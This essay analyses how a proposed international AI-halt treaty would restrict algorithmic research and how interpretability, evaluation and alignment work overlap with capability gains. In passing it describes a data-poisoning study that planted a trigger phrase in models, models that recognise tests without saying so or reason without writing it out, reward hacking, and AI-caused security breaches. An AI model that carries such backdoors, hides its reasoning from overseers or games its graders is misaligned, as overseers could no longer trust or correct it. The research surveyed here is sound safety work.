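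The November draft's exemption for specific applications offers alignment researchers little help. They want methods that work on general-purpose systems, so they can't easily present their work as an application like medical diagnosis.

This looks like a serious omission, because the end of the halt depends on progress in alignment. Alignment researchers would have to seek case-by-case decisions from a division whose main job was to prevent advances in capability. The treaty could instead treat alignment research as controlled rather than banned by default, unless the division found a specific danger. Someone would still have to decide which projects counted as alignment research, and capability researchers would have a reason to describe their work as alignment.

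After the announcement, one of the drafters said in reply to a question that they did not have good answers about what the article's details should be, and would probably spend a couple of months on them. Scher's June 2026 paper lists 28 ways of checking compliance with research restrictions but treats the choice of which research to restrict as out of scope.

### What other proposals restrict

Other proposals mostly avoid the problem by restricting something else. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines "algorithmic improvement" as an advance in AI methods that improves AI capabilities or lowers the computation, data, time or cost needed for advanced systems. This definition is about as broad as the one in the book draft, but the treaty's articles on obligations and enforcement never use the term. Countries would instead review the limit on training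 at least once a year and lower it as methods improved.

Miotti's draft treaty addresses safety research more explicitly than either version of Article VIII. It would give a new international agency the job of working out how to control very powerful AI, and the agency could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that people could build such systems safely. This guarantees that at least one institution could do the research, but relying on only one would be risky.

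Keep the Future Human, a plan by Anthony Aguirre, also centres on computation. Its example limits are 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP per second for running one. The training limit is a thousand times the one in the MIRI drafts.

The publication limits that PauseAI proposed in 2024 could also cover methods for decentralised training and improvements to the way existing models run. The group compares enforcing such a ban to enforcing bans on illegal pornography. The limits would slow the spread of a discovery, but a company could still make one, keep it secret and use it. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to notice that the training limits had become too high.

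*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan by Miotti and colleagues to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, includes a rule against AIs improving other AIs. In an online discussion, one of its authors said the rule covers only "found systems", meaning AIs that developers obtain by mathematical optimisation rather than write by hand. A reader objected that nearly every useful AI system, including ChatGPT, is a found system.

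As its author described it, the rule would let a person invent a better training method without help from AI. In 2024, it would have left most capability research unrestricted. But Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share, and perhaps all, of AI research by the time any agreement takes effect. The rule would then restrict much more capability research, and it could also prevent researchers from using AI to develop better alignment training.

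*Local detours on a narrow path*, which analyzes how the plan might work in China, gives reasons to doubt that the country could have the kind of independent national regulator the plan relies on. Local officials often benefit from the success of companies in their region and might help those companies hide violations. The same problem would affect controlled research under the MIRI drafts, because each government would monitor its own researchers before the division reviewed anything.

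A few months before the November draft, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) described a narrower approach, in which governments would ban only the specific lines of algorithmic research they identified as too dangerous. The paper rated this measure's readiness as medium, meaning it would take significant effort to put into practice. It also suggested that countries might delay dangerous AI by decades, without restricting research, if they stopped producing new AI chips. The November draft lets chip production continue, which is one reason it needs stronger rules on research.

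A 2026 proposal from IFP, a US think tank, would set thresholds for automated AI research that was likely to pose severe risks. If developers crossed one, governments would offer them incentives to move staff and computation into applications of AI, or into safety research that reduced the risks of further automation. Developers could presumably decline the incentives.

### Four ways to define the forbidden work

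A legal definition of restricted research can depend on the researcher's goal, the methods used, how much the work improves AI, or the system it produces.

*What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (TsviBT, 2024) considers a ban based on the researcher's aim. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI with human-level ability at a wide range of tasks. A government could make it illegal to write an AGI, to conspire to write one, or to pay someone whose job description mentions making one. TsviBT, who claims almost no knowledge of policy, points out that criminal courts already judge people's intentions, such as when deciding whether a killing was murder.

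A rule based on researchers' aims can treat two people differently even if they run the same experiment, which would help alignment researchers. Its main weakness is that people can disguise their aims. TsviBT gives the example of a company that claims to be making a "generalist scientist tool-AI", good at thinking but bad at acting on its own. People with harmless aims can also make dangerous discoveries. The inventors of the Transformer tested it mainly on machine translation, so a ban on trying to build AGI would probably have let them continue. They might also have qualified for the November draft's exemption for specific applications.

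A list of methods makes it clearer to researchers what is restricted and is easier for inspectors to apply. Scher proposes, among other checks, an automated review of a company's code that would report any novel training algorithm as a violation. This example assumes that restricted research is defined by method, though the paper takes no position on where the boundary should be.

Lists of restricted research go out of date. LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* describes a "governance misspecification problem", in which a legal rule relies on a proxy for what matters and the proxy stops working, because of careless drafting or unforeseen changes in technology. Even basic terms can change. According to a note to the book draft, AlphaGo, a leading system in 2016, does not fit neatly into today's division of AI into pre-training, post-training and running a model.

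Scher and colleagues partly avoid this with a list of approved techniques. Monitored training runs could use only methods on the list, so a new technique would be off limits until someone approved it. But this would also block new alignment methods, and researchers might need to test such a method in a training run before they could show that it deserved approval.

A definition by effect comes closest to what a halt needs to prevent, which is work that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. Miotti's "algorithmic improvement" is defined this way, as are most of the clauses in the two versions of Article VIII. But researchers usually learn how large an effect is by running the experiment, when it is too late to prevent the discovery. Small experiments can also understate the effect of methods that depend on scale. The MIRI drafts provide secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries,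 but a researcher who feared punishment might not use them. An effect rule would also restrict alignment methods that also made models more capable.

The remaining option is to define the offence by the resulting system. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025) argues against banning "whatever" could cause human extinction, because nobody could prove a violation until it was too late. The book draft's definition of superintelligence is open to this criticism because it covers any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The November draft has a milder form of the problem. To decide whether research would "materially advance" towards superintelligence, officials would have to predict the route to a system nobody has built.

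The lawyer would instead ban measurable precursors, such as a system's ability to copy itself or acquire resources on a large scale. Developers would face strict liability, so a court could punish them without proof of intent or carelessness. The post questions TsviBT's comparison with murder, because society can survive a wrong verdict in a murder case. It also warns that companies facing only fines would treat them as a cost of doing business and do only what the wording of the law requires, as multinationals do with tax.

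The post offers the precise numbers in nuclear and missile control as an example to follow, including 8 kg of plutonium and a missile that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. These figures are not really bans, since the first guides nuclear inspectors and the second guides export decisions. They show that officials can agree on numbers before a disaster, but such numbers suit training better than research. An evaluator can test whether a trained model can copy itself, but a new training algorithm has no such abilities until someone uses it to build a model.

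Drafters could reduce some of these problems by combining definitions. The book draft already does this by presuming that unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. A prosecutor would then need to prove the size of a training run, not the developer's intentions. A similar presumption might work for research. Work on a listed method would count as capability research unless the researcher had registered it in advance and shown its safety purpose. The division would still have to judge that purpose, but alignment researchers could get an answer before they started.

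## Which experiments the thresholds and exemptions would allow

A project that Article VIII allowed would still have to comply with Articles IV and V of the November draft. Article IV limits the size of a training run, and Article V limits the computers that people can use without supervision. Both limits are numerical, so we can work out fairly precisely which safety experiments they would allow.

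### The rules for each size of run

Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training. Nobody has to report or seek approval for a run below 10^22 FLOP.

For a run in the middle band, between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the country would send the Coalition Technical Body an estimate of the total FLOP and give its staff access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility would both have to approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse or demand changes. They would also check that the code used only methods on the approved-technique list. During the run, the Technical Body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities or behaviour. Researchers could make only small changes to the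 procedure that the Technical Body had approved beforehand.

This is a lot of procedure for a fairly cheap experiment. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a 10^24 FLOP run costs around a million dollars. At the same price per FLOP, a 10^22 FLOP run would cost about $10,000.

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any process that optimises a model's weights. This includes fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on selected examples, but not running a model or writing better prompts for it.

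### Turning FLOP into models

A standard rule of thumb converts these limits into sizes of model:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are, roughly, the model's weights, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on, each a little shorter than an average word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

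By this rule, 10^22 FLOP is enough to train a model with 7 billion parameters on about 240 billion tokens. The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is enough to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens. Developers can also trade parameters for tokens, or the reverse, so a model with 13 billion parameters would reach 10^22 FLOP after about 130 billion tokens.

### The limit on hardware

Under Article V, any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips must be in a facility that the country has declared and that inspectors can monitor. The draft counts chips in the same building together. Two servers with eight H100s each would be exempt, but adding a third would bring all 24 chips under the rule. Three professors in the same building who each owned one server could therefore be covered even if they had never worked together. They could keep their chips, but they might have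 to move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this very onerous, because many people already rent computers that way.

Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed with 8-bit numbers perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. They would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. The drafters call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. Both times would roughly double with the more precise 16-bit numbers. A small lab could therefore use its own chips for any run that needs no approval, but a run near the ceiling would be impractical without a declared facility.

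A declared facility might not suit a safety lab either. Article VII allows the Technical Body to restrict the connections between chips so that they can run existing models but cannot train new ones efficiently. A lab could then be unable in practice to do a small training run that the rules permit. If inspectors couldn't verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

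### Where safety work falls on this scale

**Analysing a model's internals.** Interpretability researchers mostly run an existing model and record what happens inside it, which involves no training, so they could keep studying models much larger than anyone would be allowed to train. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have published the weights of many of them. The hardware limit isn't much of an obstacle, since DeepSeek-R1, a large Chinese model with open weights, needs about 700 GB of memory and 16 H100s have 1,280 GB in total.

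Some of this work does involve training a small extra network that separates the model's activity into recognisable features. Training one with 500 million parameters on 10 billion tokens would take 3 × 10^19 FLOP, and training a separate one for each of 80 layers would take 2.4 × 10^21. Both are well under the first limit.

**Training a model with a deliberate flaw.** Researchers sometimes build a flaw into a model to learn how such flaws arise and whether tests can find them. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest published experiment on one such flaw. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch and added documents to the training data that taught a model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. About 250 such documents were enough at every size from 600 million to 13 billion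 parameters, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The models with 7 billion parameters took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP each, so they would have needed no approval. The nine largest took about 2 × 10^22 each and would have needed inspectors. Without those nine, Souly and colleagues could still have found the pattern, but over a 12-fold range of sizes instead of a 22-fold one. The narrower range would have weakened the evidence, since the main question was whether larger models are harder to poison.

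The 72 runs total about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or six months on 16 H100s. It helps that the draft's limits apply to each run separately. But its definition of a training run also includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches", meaning sets of runs that try different settings. An official could argue that 72 variations on one experiment are such a search, in which case the whole project would need approval.

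The power to pause a run also complicates this kind of research. If researchers train a model to misbehave and the experiment works, the model will show worrying behaviour. The inspectors would have to know in advance which behaviour to expect and agree to let the run continue.

**Post-training on feedback.** Suppose researchers have people compare 400,000 answers of 500 tokens each from a 70-billion-parameter model, then train the model once on all of them. Training on these 200 million tokens would take about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the approval-free limit. With 10^22 FLOP, the same model could train on 24 billion tokens.

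Recent reasoning models need much more post-training compute than the limit allows. DeepSeek made R1 by post-training its earlier model V3, largely on problems with checkable answers. Scher and colleagues give about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 and 4 × 10^24 for R1. The difference is about ten times the post-training limit, though this is only a rough guide because both figures are rounded. Alignment researchers could study how this kind of training changes a model's goals only on a much smaller scale.

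It is also unclear whether several rounds of post-training on one model count together toward the limit. If they don't, a developer could split a large run into pieces of just under 10^23 FLOP. *Keep the Future Human* prevents this by adding the computation for fine-tuning to the original model's total. But if the MIRI draft adopted that rule and kept its own ceiling, nobody could fine-tune V3, which has already passed 10^24 FLOP. A separate running total for post-training would be better for safety research.

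**Evaluating a frontier model.** An evaluator who only asks a model questions isn't training it, so Article IV doesn't limit this work. Some evaluators also fine-tune a model to find out whether it has abilities it doesn't normally show. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens would take about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which is far below the limit. Access to the model is a bigger problem, because the draft allows the Technical Body to test newly trained models but doesn't give independent evaluators a right to examine a company's private weights.

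The table compares these examples. The times assume 16 H100s at the speed given above.

| Work | FLOP | Time | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature network for one layer | 3 × 10^19 | 30 minutes | No approval |
| Training a 70B model on human comparisons | 8 × 10^19 | 1.5 hours | No approval |
| Flawed 7B model | 6 × 10^21 | 4 days | No approval |
| Flawed 13B model | 2 × 10^22 | 15 days | Inspectors and approved techniques |
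| Post-training on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 | Roughly 10^24 | 2 years | Banned |
| Training a model like DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 years | Banned |

So Article IV would leave much of current safety research alone, but also much capability research. About half of the innovations in Barnett's study needed no more than around 10^21 FLOP, as Scher notes, and that is a tenth of the approval-free limit. Article IV restricts training by size, not purpose, so only Article VIII could stop those experiments.

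### The exemption clause

Article IV allows the Technical Body to authorise exemptions, which the draft calls "carveouts". Its examples are safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the body's Director-General considers safe. An exemption can permit a supervised training run above 10^24 FLOP, or create a presumption that the body will approve a certain kind of run in the middle band. That presumption would probably be enough for the nine largest models in the poisoning experiment.

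The United States and China could each veto an exemption, since both sit on the Executive Council and any council member can overrule the Technical Body. They also jointly appoint the Director-General for a four-year term. A safety lab in either country would therefore need at least the other country's tacit consent to get an exemption. Each government might suspect that a large "safety evaluation" in the other country was really capability research. The draft includes no criteria for granting an exemption, no deadline for a decision and no appeal.

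The clause also fits alignment research poorly. It lists evaluations but not alignment training or interpretability, although the phrase "such as" means it could include both. Evaluators mostly test existing models, so they rarely need a training run above the ceiling. Researchers developing new training methods are more likely to need one.

The wording has two further gaps. The clause allows exemptions for runs above the general ceiling, but it doesn't mention the separate limit on post-training, where much alignment work happens. It also doesn't specify that an exempt run may use methods outside the approved-technique list, so a strict inspector could conclude that an alignment team may do a very large run, but only with approved methods.

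### New methods and the approved list

The approved list would keep new alignment methods out of any run above 10^22 FLOP, and researchers might need such a run to show that a method deserved approval. The approval-free band partly solves this problem, because the list doesn't apply there. Researchers could test a method on a small model, then use the results to ask the Technical Body for permission to use it in larger runs. This would work best for post-training methods, since 10^22 FLOP is enough to do a lot of further training on an existing model. It would work less well for methods that change how a model learns from the start, such as removing dangerous material from the training data or designing a network whose internals are easier to understand. Researchers could test those only on models of roughly 7 billion parameters, and a method that works at that size may fail in a larger model.

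MIRI's explanation of the list makes the problem worse. Under Article IV, the Technical Body can add techniques to the list. But according to MIRI, monitored runs could use algorithms from before the agreement, while any algorithm developed later "would be a violation of the research restrictions". On that reading, a new method would be evidence of a violation, and researchers who asked for approval would be reporting themselves. This can't be quite the intended rule, because the draft also permits controlled research, some of which would presumably produce new methods.

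Scher's later paper suggests a narrower check for new methods "of relevance". A method would pass if it was already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. Some alignment techniques could qualify as irrelevant, but one that helps control frontier models might not.

The Technical Body could reduce the difficulty by approving a method for a single run at one facility, with inspectors controlling access to the resulting weights. After seeing the results, it could decide whether to add the method to the list. Article IV doesn't clearly rule this out, but the draft doesn't provide for it either. Since new ways of selecting or generating data also count as methods, even a new procedure for collecting human feedback might need a decision from the Technical Body.

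### Are the limits too low?

MIRI would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but developers can measure those only after training, when it may be too late. It limits FLOP instead, a cruder measure that developers can calculate before they start. Nobody knows what size of run would be dangerous, so MIRI describes the ceiling as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to build superintelligence with the methods and data available before the agreement. The limit for runs that need no approval is a second gamble, that 10^22 FLOP will not be enough even with methods that people discover illegally afterwards.

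MIRI also gives more practical reasons. The drafters expected the agreement to take effect one or two years after they wrote it, and they wanted a margin for better algorithms in the meantime. They chose 10^22 FLOP partly because hobbyists were unlikely to exceed it by accident and because models of that size had so far seemed harmless. They set the post-training limit because governments can't take back published weights but can try to prevent large modifications to them.

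Other proposals set thresholds anywhere from 10^21 to 10^27 FLOP. *Taking control* (2023) also recommended a moratorium above 10^24 FLOP, on the grounds that most AI development needs far less. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists thresholds ranging from Miotti and Wasil's 10^21 FLOP to PauseAI's 10^25. Among the proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the strict ceilings range from 10^24 to 10^27. In existing law, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26. But these laws impose duties on developers rather than banning models, so a badly chosen threshold matters less than it would in a ban.

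Critics of the low limits point out that much larger existing models haven't caused a catastrophe. One critic calculated that 16 H100s would take almost 2,000 years to repeat a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The critic proposed allowing about 64 chips, which would still take around 50 years to match such a model even if algorithms became ten times as efficient. This objection is reasonable if the aim is only to stop people from secretly passing the current frontier. However, 64 chips could reach the draft's own ceiling in six months. Allowing for only a tenfold gain in efficiency is also too little for a halt that might last decades, since algorithms improving 3× a year would reach it in about two years.

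The ceiling has also become less strict since the drafters chose it. If methods have improved 3× a year since August 2025, a run of 10^24 FLOP in December 2026 can achieve about as much as 4 × 10^24 FLOP with the older methods, which is roughly what DeepSeek-R1 used. Another critic worries that superintelligence might need only 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in little more than a day, and if that is right, no limit in this range would help.

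For safety research, the ceiling probably matters less than the lower limits. Raising the approval-free limit to 10^23 FLOP would let researchers train each of the 13-billion-parameter models without inspectors, but would also give anyone with an illegal method ten times as much computation. Approving safety experiments quickly would provide most of the benefit with less risk.

The limits could also fall. If the Technical Body cut the approval-free limit by two-thirds each year to keep pace with better algorithms, the 7-billion-parameter models in the poisoning experiment would need approval after about six months. In an emergency, the Director-General could lower the limit immediately for 30 days. The draft doesn't specify what would happen to a run already under way.

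## Where safety research and capability research overlap

Under the November draft, most safety teams could continue their current experiments without asking for permission. Whether that is safe depends on what other people could do with the results. Interpretability, evaluations and alignment training have each helped developers build more capable systems, but in different ways and to very different degrees.

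### How induction heads led to H3

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out in detail what a model computes. They run text through it and record the activity of its parts, then turn off or alter some of those parts to see how the output changes. Someone who knows how a network does something useful may be able to design another network that does it better or more efficiently.

The best-documented case begins with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic of why language models predict a text better the more of it they have read. This improvement, called in-context learning, happens without any change to the model's weights. It lets a user teach a model a task by putting a few examples in the prompt. It also matters for safety, because a model's behavior is harder to predict after a long text if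 the model adapts as it reads.

Part of the explanation is a mechanism called an induction head. Attention heads are the components of a Transformer that move information between tokens. Suppose a text mentions "Anna Petrov" and the name "Anna" appears again later. A head in an early layer has already stored at each token a record of the token before it, so "Petrov" carries a record of "Anna". At the second "Anna", a head in a later layer uses that record to locate "Petrov" and makes it a more likely continuation. This works for any pair of tokens, including random pairs that never occurred in training.

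Olsson and colleagues followed 34 Transformers through training and switched off individual attention heads more than 50,000 times. In models with at least two layers, most in-context learning appeared abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at the same time as induction heads formed. The evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning is strong for small attention-only models but mostly correlational for large models.

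Nine months later, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used this work to design a competitor to the Transformer. Attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. A state space model is cheaper because it carries forward a running summary, or state:

state_i = A × state_(i−1) + B × input_i

output_i = C × state_i + D × input_i

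These models did well on audio but badly on language. To find out why, Fu and colleagues tested them on two toy tasks. They cited an argument by Olsson and colleagues that the skills these tasks require account for most in-context learning. In the induction-head task, a special marker appears somewhere in a sequence of 30 tokens and again at the end, and the model must produce the token that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads a list of pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and must answer "2".

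The existing state space models failed, apparently because they could not hold on to a token that followed a particular event or compare tokens across the sequence. Fu and colleagues built a layer, H3, to do both:

output = Q × diag(shift(K) × V)

Q, K and V are three versions of the input. "Shift" is a state space model that stores the last few tokens, and "diag" is one that can store information for the rest of the text. When the layer processes "2", the shift model still holds "a", so the inner multiplication passes the "2" to the diag model, which stores it. When "a" appears again, the outer multiplication outputs the "2". An induction head does much the same job in two steps.

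The table gives the results Fu and colleagues report. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Random guessing would score 5% on the first task and 25% on the second.

| Design | Induction-head task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (older) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
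| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

H3 alone closed most of the gap with the Transformer, and a hybrid of H3 and two attention layers beat the Transformer. The fifth row weakens the case that safety research fed capability research here. Gated State Spaces fails the induction-head task almost completely, yet with the same two attention layers it comes within 0.2 of the H3 hybrid. The idea taken from interpretability therefore mattered a lot to the pure state space model and very little to the version that beat the Transformer. Fu and colleagues also credit a different paper for the associative recall task, which pointed to the same weakness, so they might have found their design without the Anthropic study.

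Still, the influence was real, and the research continued. Tri Dao, who worked on H3, later co-developed Mamba, a related design that several companies have combined with attention in their models.

The H3 case also suggests that the line between safety and capability research would be hard to enforce during a halt. By the standard formula, each model in the last column took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP to train, or 40 minutes on the 16 H100s that the November draft would leave unmonitored. Neither version of Article VIII covers looking for induction heads in an existing model, but the book draft's version would cover designing H3. So a treaty could permit the first study and restrict the second, but anyone prepared to break the rules could still have taken the central idea from the first.

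Even the Anthropic study went beyond observation. Olsson and colleagues got some of their best causal evidence by changing the Transformer's design so that induction heads formed at a different point in training, and the timing of in-context learning shifted too. An official who read the book draft literally could call that research on network design.

### Editing models and choosing their training data

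In early 2023, people who looked for capability gains from mechanistic interpretability found little apart from H3 and a successor, Hyena. Most capability advances had come from broad intuitions and trial and error. The short list may not be reassuring, since interpretability hadn't done much for alignment by then either. If the tools were too weak to be useful for anything, better ones would help both alignment and capabilities.

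The count also depends on what qualifies as interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* includes informal analysis, such as the study of "attention sinks", which are tokens that attract a lot of attention for no obvious reason. It credits such work with many fundamental improvements and urges researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement. Following this sensible advice would make the field more useful, but also harder to exempt from a ban on capability research.

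A more direct route is to edit a model's weights by hand, or to have another model do it. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) describes an experiment at MIT in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model. Astra could inspect the weights with Python, try practice questions, and ask for up to 50 rounds of testing. Over about 20 hours, it changed roughly 0.016% of the weights, without using the ordinary training procedure to calculate the changes. The small model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

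Most of that gain came from fixing a fault. Before the edit, the model hit the length limit on 93% of the problems, usually because it repeated itself. After the edit, it hit the limit on 33%. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the unedited model already scores 44–52% with its long "thinking" mode off, which is how its makers ship it. On a Google model that rarely gets stuck, Astra's edits raised the score only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. The experiment is decent evidence that an AI system can find and fix a specific fault, but very little evidence that editing can make a model better at mathematics.

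The part of the experiment in which Astra read weights may matter more in the long run. According to 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra爆改Qwen大脑* (2026), a Chinese news report, Astra could tell from the weights alone which game each of several identically built networks played. In small language models, it picked out the attention heads that copy earlier text, a simple version of the search that Olsson and colleagues had to do themselves. If such searches become easy, developers might collect many mechanisms worth copying. Franzen reports that Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI, responded that successful weight editing could speed up dangerous progress.

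The November draft's rules are also a poor fit for editing. An edit would probably count as training, but nearly all the computation goes into running the model that does the editing, and Article IV does not limit running models.

Developers also use interpretability on training data. Ai2, a US research institute that publishes its training data and code, described one such project in September 2026. Goodfire, an interpretability startup, used Ai2's materials to predict how a round of training would change a model's behaviour. It then traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested fixes that kept the broader capability gains. This is useful safety work, but the same method could presumably also find the examples behind good results, and better data was the larger source of progress in the small-model experiments that Dwarkesh Podcast published.

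There is commercial demand for such tools. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. The interest came from a safety problem, but a company must also solve this kind of problem to sell its product.

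### The turn towards near-term tools

The two best-known industrial teams have moved away from the kind of research that produced induction heads. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes Google DeepMind's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems and measuring the results. Anthropic's team followed on 3 December 2026. It used to aim at a full understanding of how models work and now favours research likely to affect safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026).

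Reading what a model writes may be getting less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Investigators also need to know what a model was responding to when it did something harmful, and several recent incidents have made this urgent.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a tool that turns a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. It uses two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe a pattern of activity in words, and the other learns to reconstruct the pattern from that description alone. Both receive a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original. Nothing directly rewards true or readable descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative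 during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model seemed to recognise a test without mentioning it.

A description of this kind is much less useful to a network designer than a mechanism like the induction head. The turn towards near-term tools has therefore probably reduced the overlap with capability research, though neither team gives that as its reason. Some overlap remains, because Anthropic's team also wants to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment, and a method that could do this might also help predict how training will shape its abilities.

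A halt could also restrict the new tools. Training two copies of a large model is post-training, so the draft's limits would apply. The procedure also relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and is trained to favor those that earn a reward. Rules that froze reinforcement learning to prevent capability gains could also block tools like this one.

### Whether to publish interpretability research

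H3 and Hyena were central to a 2023 argument among alignment researchers about whether to publish mechanistic interpretability research at all.

The main argument for publishing safety research is that if alignment is hard, many people will have to work on it and build on each other's results. Newcomers and outsiders can't read documents that circulate only among friends, and independent researchers need publications to get jobs and funding. Publication also exposes mistakes. Interpretability research is easier to publish because it is close enough to established science for academic conferences to accept it.

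However, publication is irreversible, and most people who read a machine-learning paper care more about making models work better than about alignment, so a larger share of the benefit goes to capability as the audience grows. A few findings also account for most of the effect on capability, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm has learned very little about what would happen if they published a discovery on the scale of the Transformer.

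A compromise would be to decide how widely to share each finding. New examples of a known kind of mechanism seem safe to publish anywhere, as do most probes, which are simple detectors for whether a model represents a particular fact. A basic insight into how networks store information deserves more care, and its discoverers could show it to a few trusted groups before deciding whether to share it more widely. Some researchers wanted to go further and keep most of the field inside a closed community that promised not to use its findings to build stronger models.

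Critics of secrecy had good arguments. Many techniques that make a network easier to interpret also make it perform worse, so competitors gain little from them. Beginners' first projects were very unlikely to create the hazards they worried about. Researchers could usually have chosen a better project than one that would do harm when published, so choosing a topic matters more than deciding where to publish.

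The closed community barely exists. One supporter of the idea, describing how sharing would work outside a single organisation, mostly suggested keeping results within one research group. A halt might change this, since the MIRI drafts already provide secure channels for accidental discoveries, and a treaty body could use similar ones to pass sensitive findings between safety teams. With large training runs banned, a published insight also could not go straight into a frontier model, though it would remain available to anyone training illegally and to everyone once the halt ended.

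### Evaluations as training targets

An evaluator writes a set of tasks, decides how to mark the answers, and runs the model on the tasks. This doesn't change the model, but a developer can use the same tasks and marking scheme to train it by rewarding high scores. Training this way is easiest where a computer can mark the answers, as in mathematics and programming.

H3 is partly an example of this too. Researchers first used the toy tasks to explain what Transformers can do, then to diagnose what other networks couldn't do, and finally to specify what a new one had to do. In the MIT experiment, Astra needed a way to score its changes as much as it needed access to the weights.

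Some safety tests would help capability researchers much more than others. A difficult virology or software engineering exam is a good target for anyone who wants a model with those skills. A test of whether a model lies to its user is less useful for capability research, although a company might still train on it to sell a more trustworthy product. That would mainly harm safety, because the model may learn to do well on the test's questions but stay unreliable elsewhere. Evaluators therefore have reason to keep some tests private, which would also limit how much the tests help capability research.

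### Drawing out what a model can already do

A test result is only useful to a regulator if the evaluator has found the conditions under which the model performs best. Evaluators call the search for these conditions elicitation. They reword the prompt, give the model tools, let it work longer, or fine-tune it briefly on similar tasks.

An evaluator who ran the Qwen model only in thinking mode would have reported a score of 7.9% on MATH-500 and missed most of what the model could do. Switching that mode off changes no weights, but it raises the score roughly sixfold, about as much as Astra's edit did. The improvement on that test is the same whether people call it elicitation, repair or capability research.

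Elicitation can still draw out only the capabilities that training has already put into a model, so its gains have a limit, though nobody knows where that limit is. Better training methods raise the limit. But under a halt, elicitation would be one of the few legal ways to get more out of existing models, so companies would have strong reason to invest in it. By publishing their elicitation methods, evaluators would in effect be telling companies how to make permitted models stronger.

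Governments would still need the tests, though. The Coalition Technical Body would rely on them when it reviewed the training limits, and it would learn more from tests that elicit a model's best performance than from careless ones. Without elicitation, officials might also approve a model as harmless and learn from its users later that it is harmful.

Outsiders currently depend heavily on what companies choose to measure. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. It argues that the public and governments need this information when the world is considering whether to slow AI development. These measures reveal something about capabilities without showing competitors how to reproduce them.

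Outside evaluators have begun to work inside the companies as well. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site project in which Transluce staff will check how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grading). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

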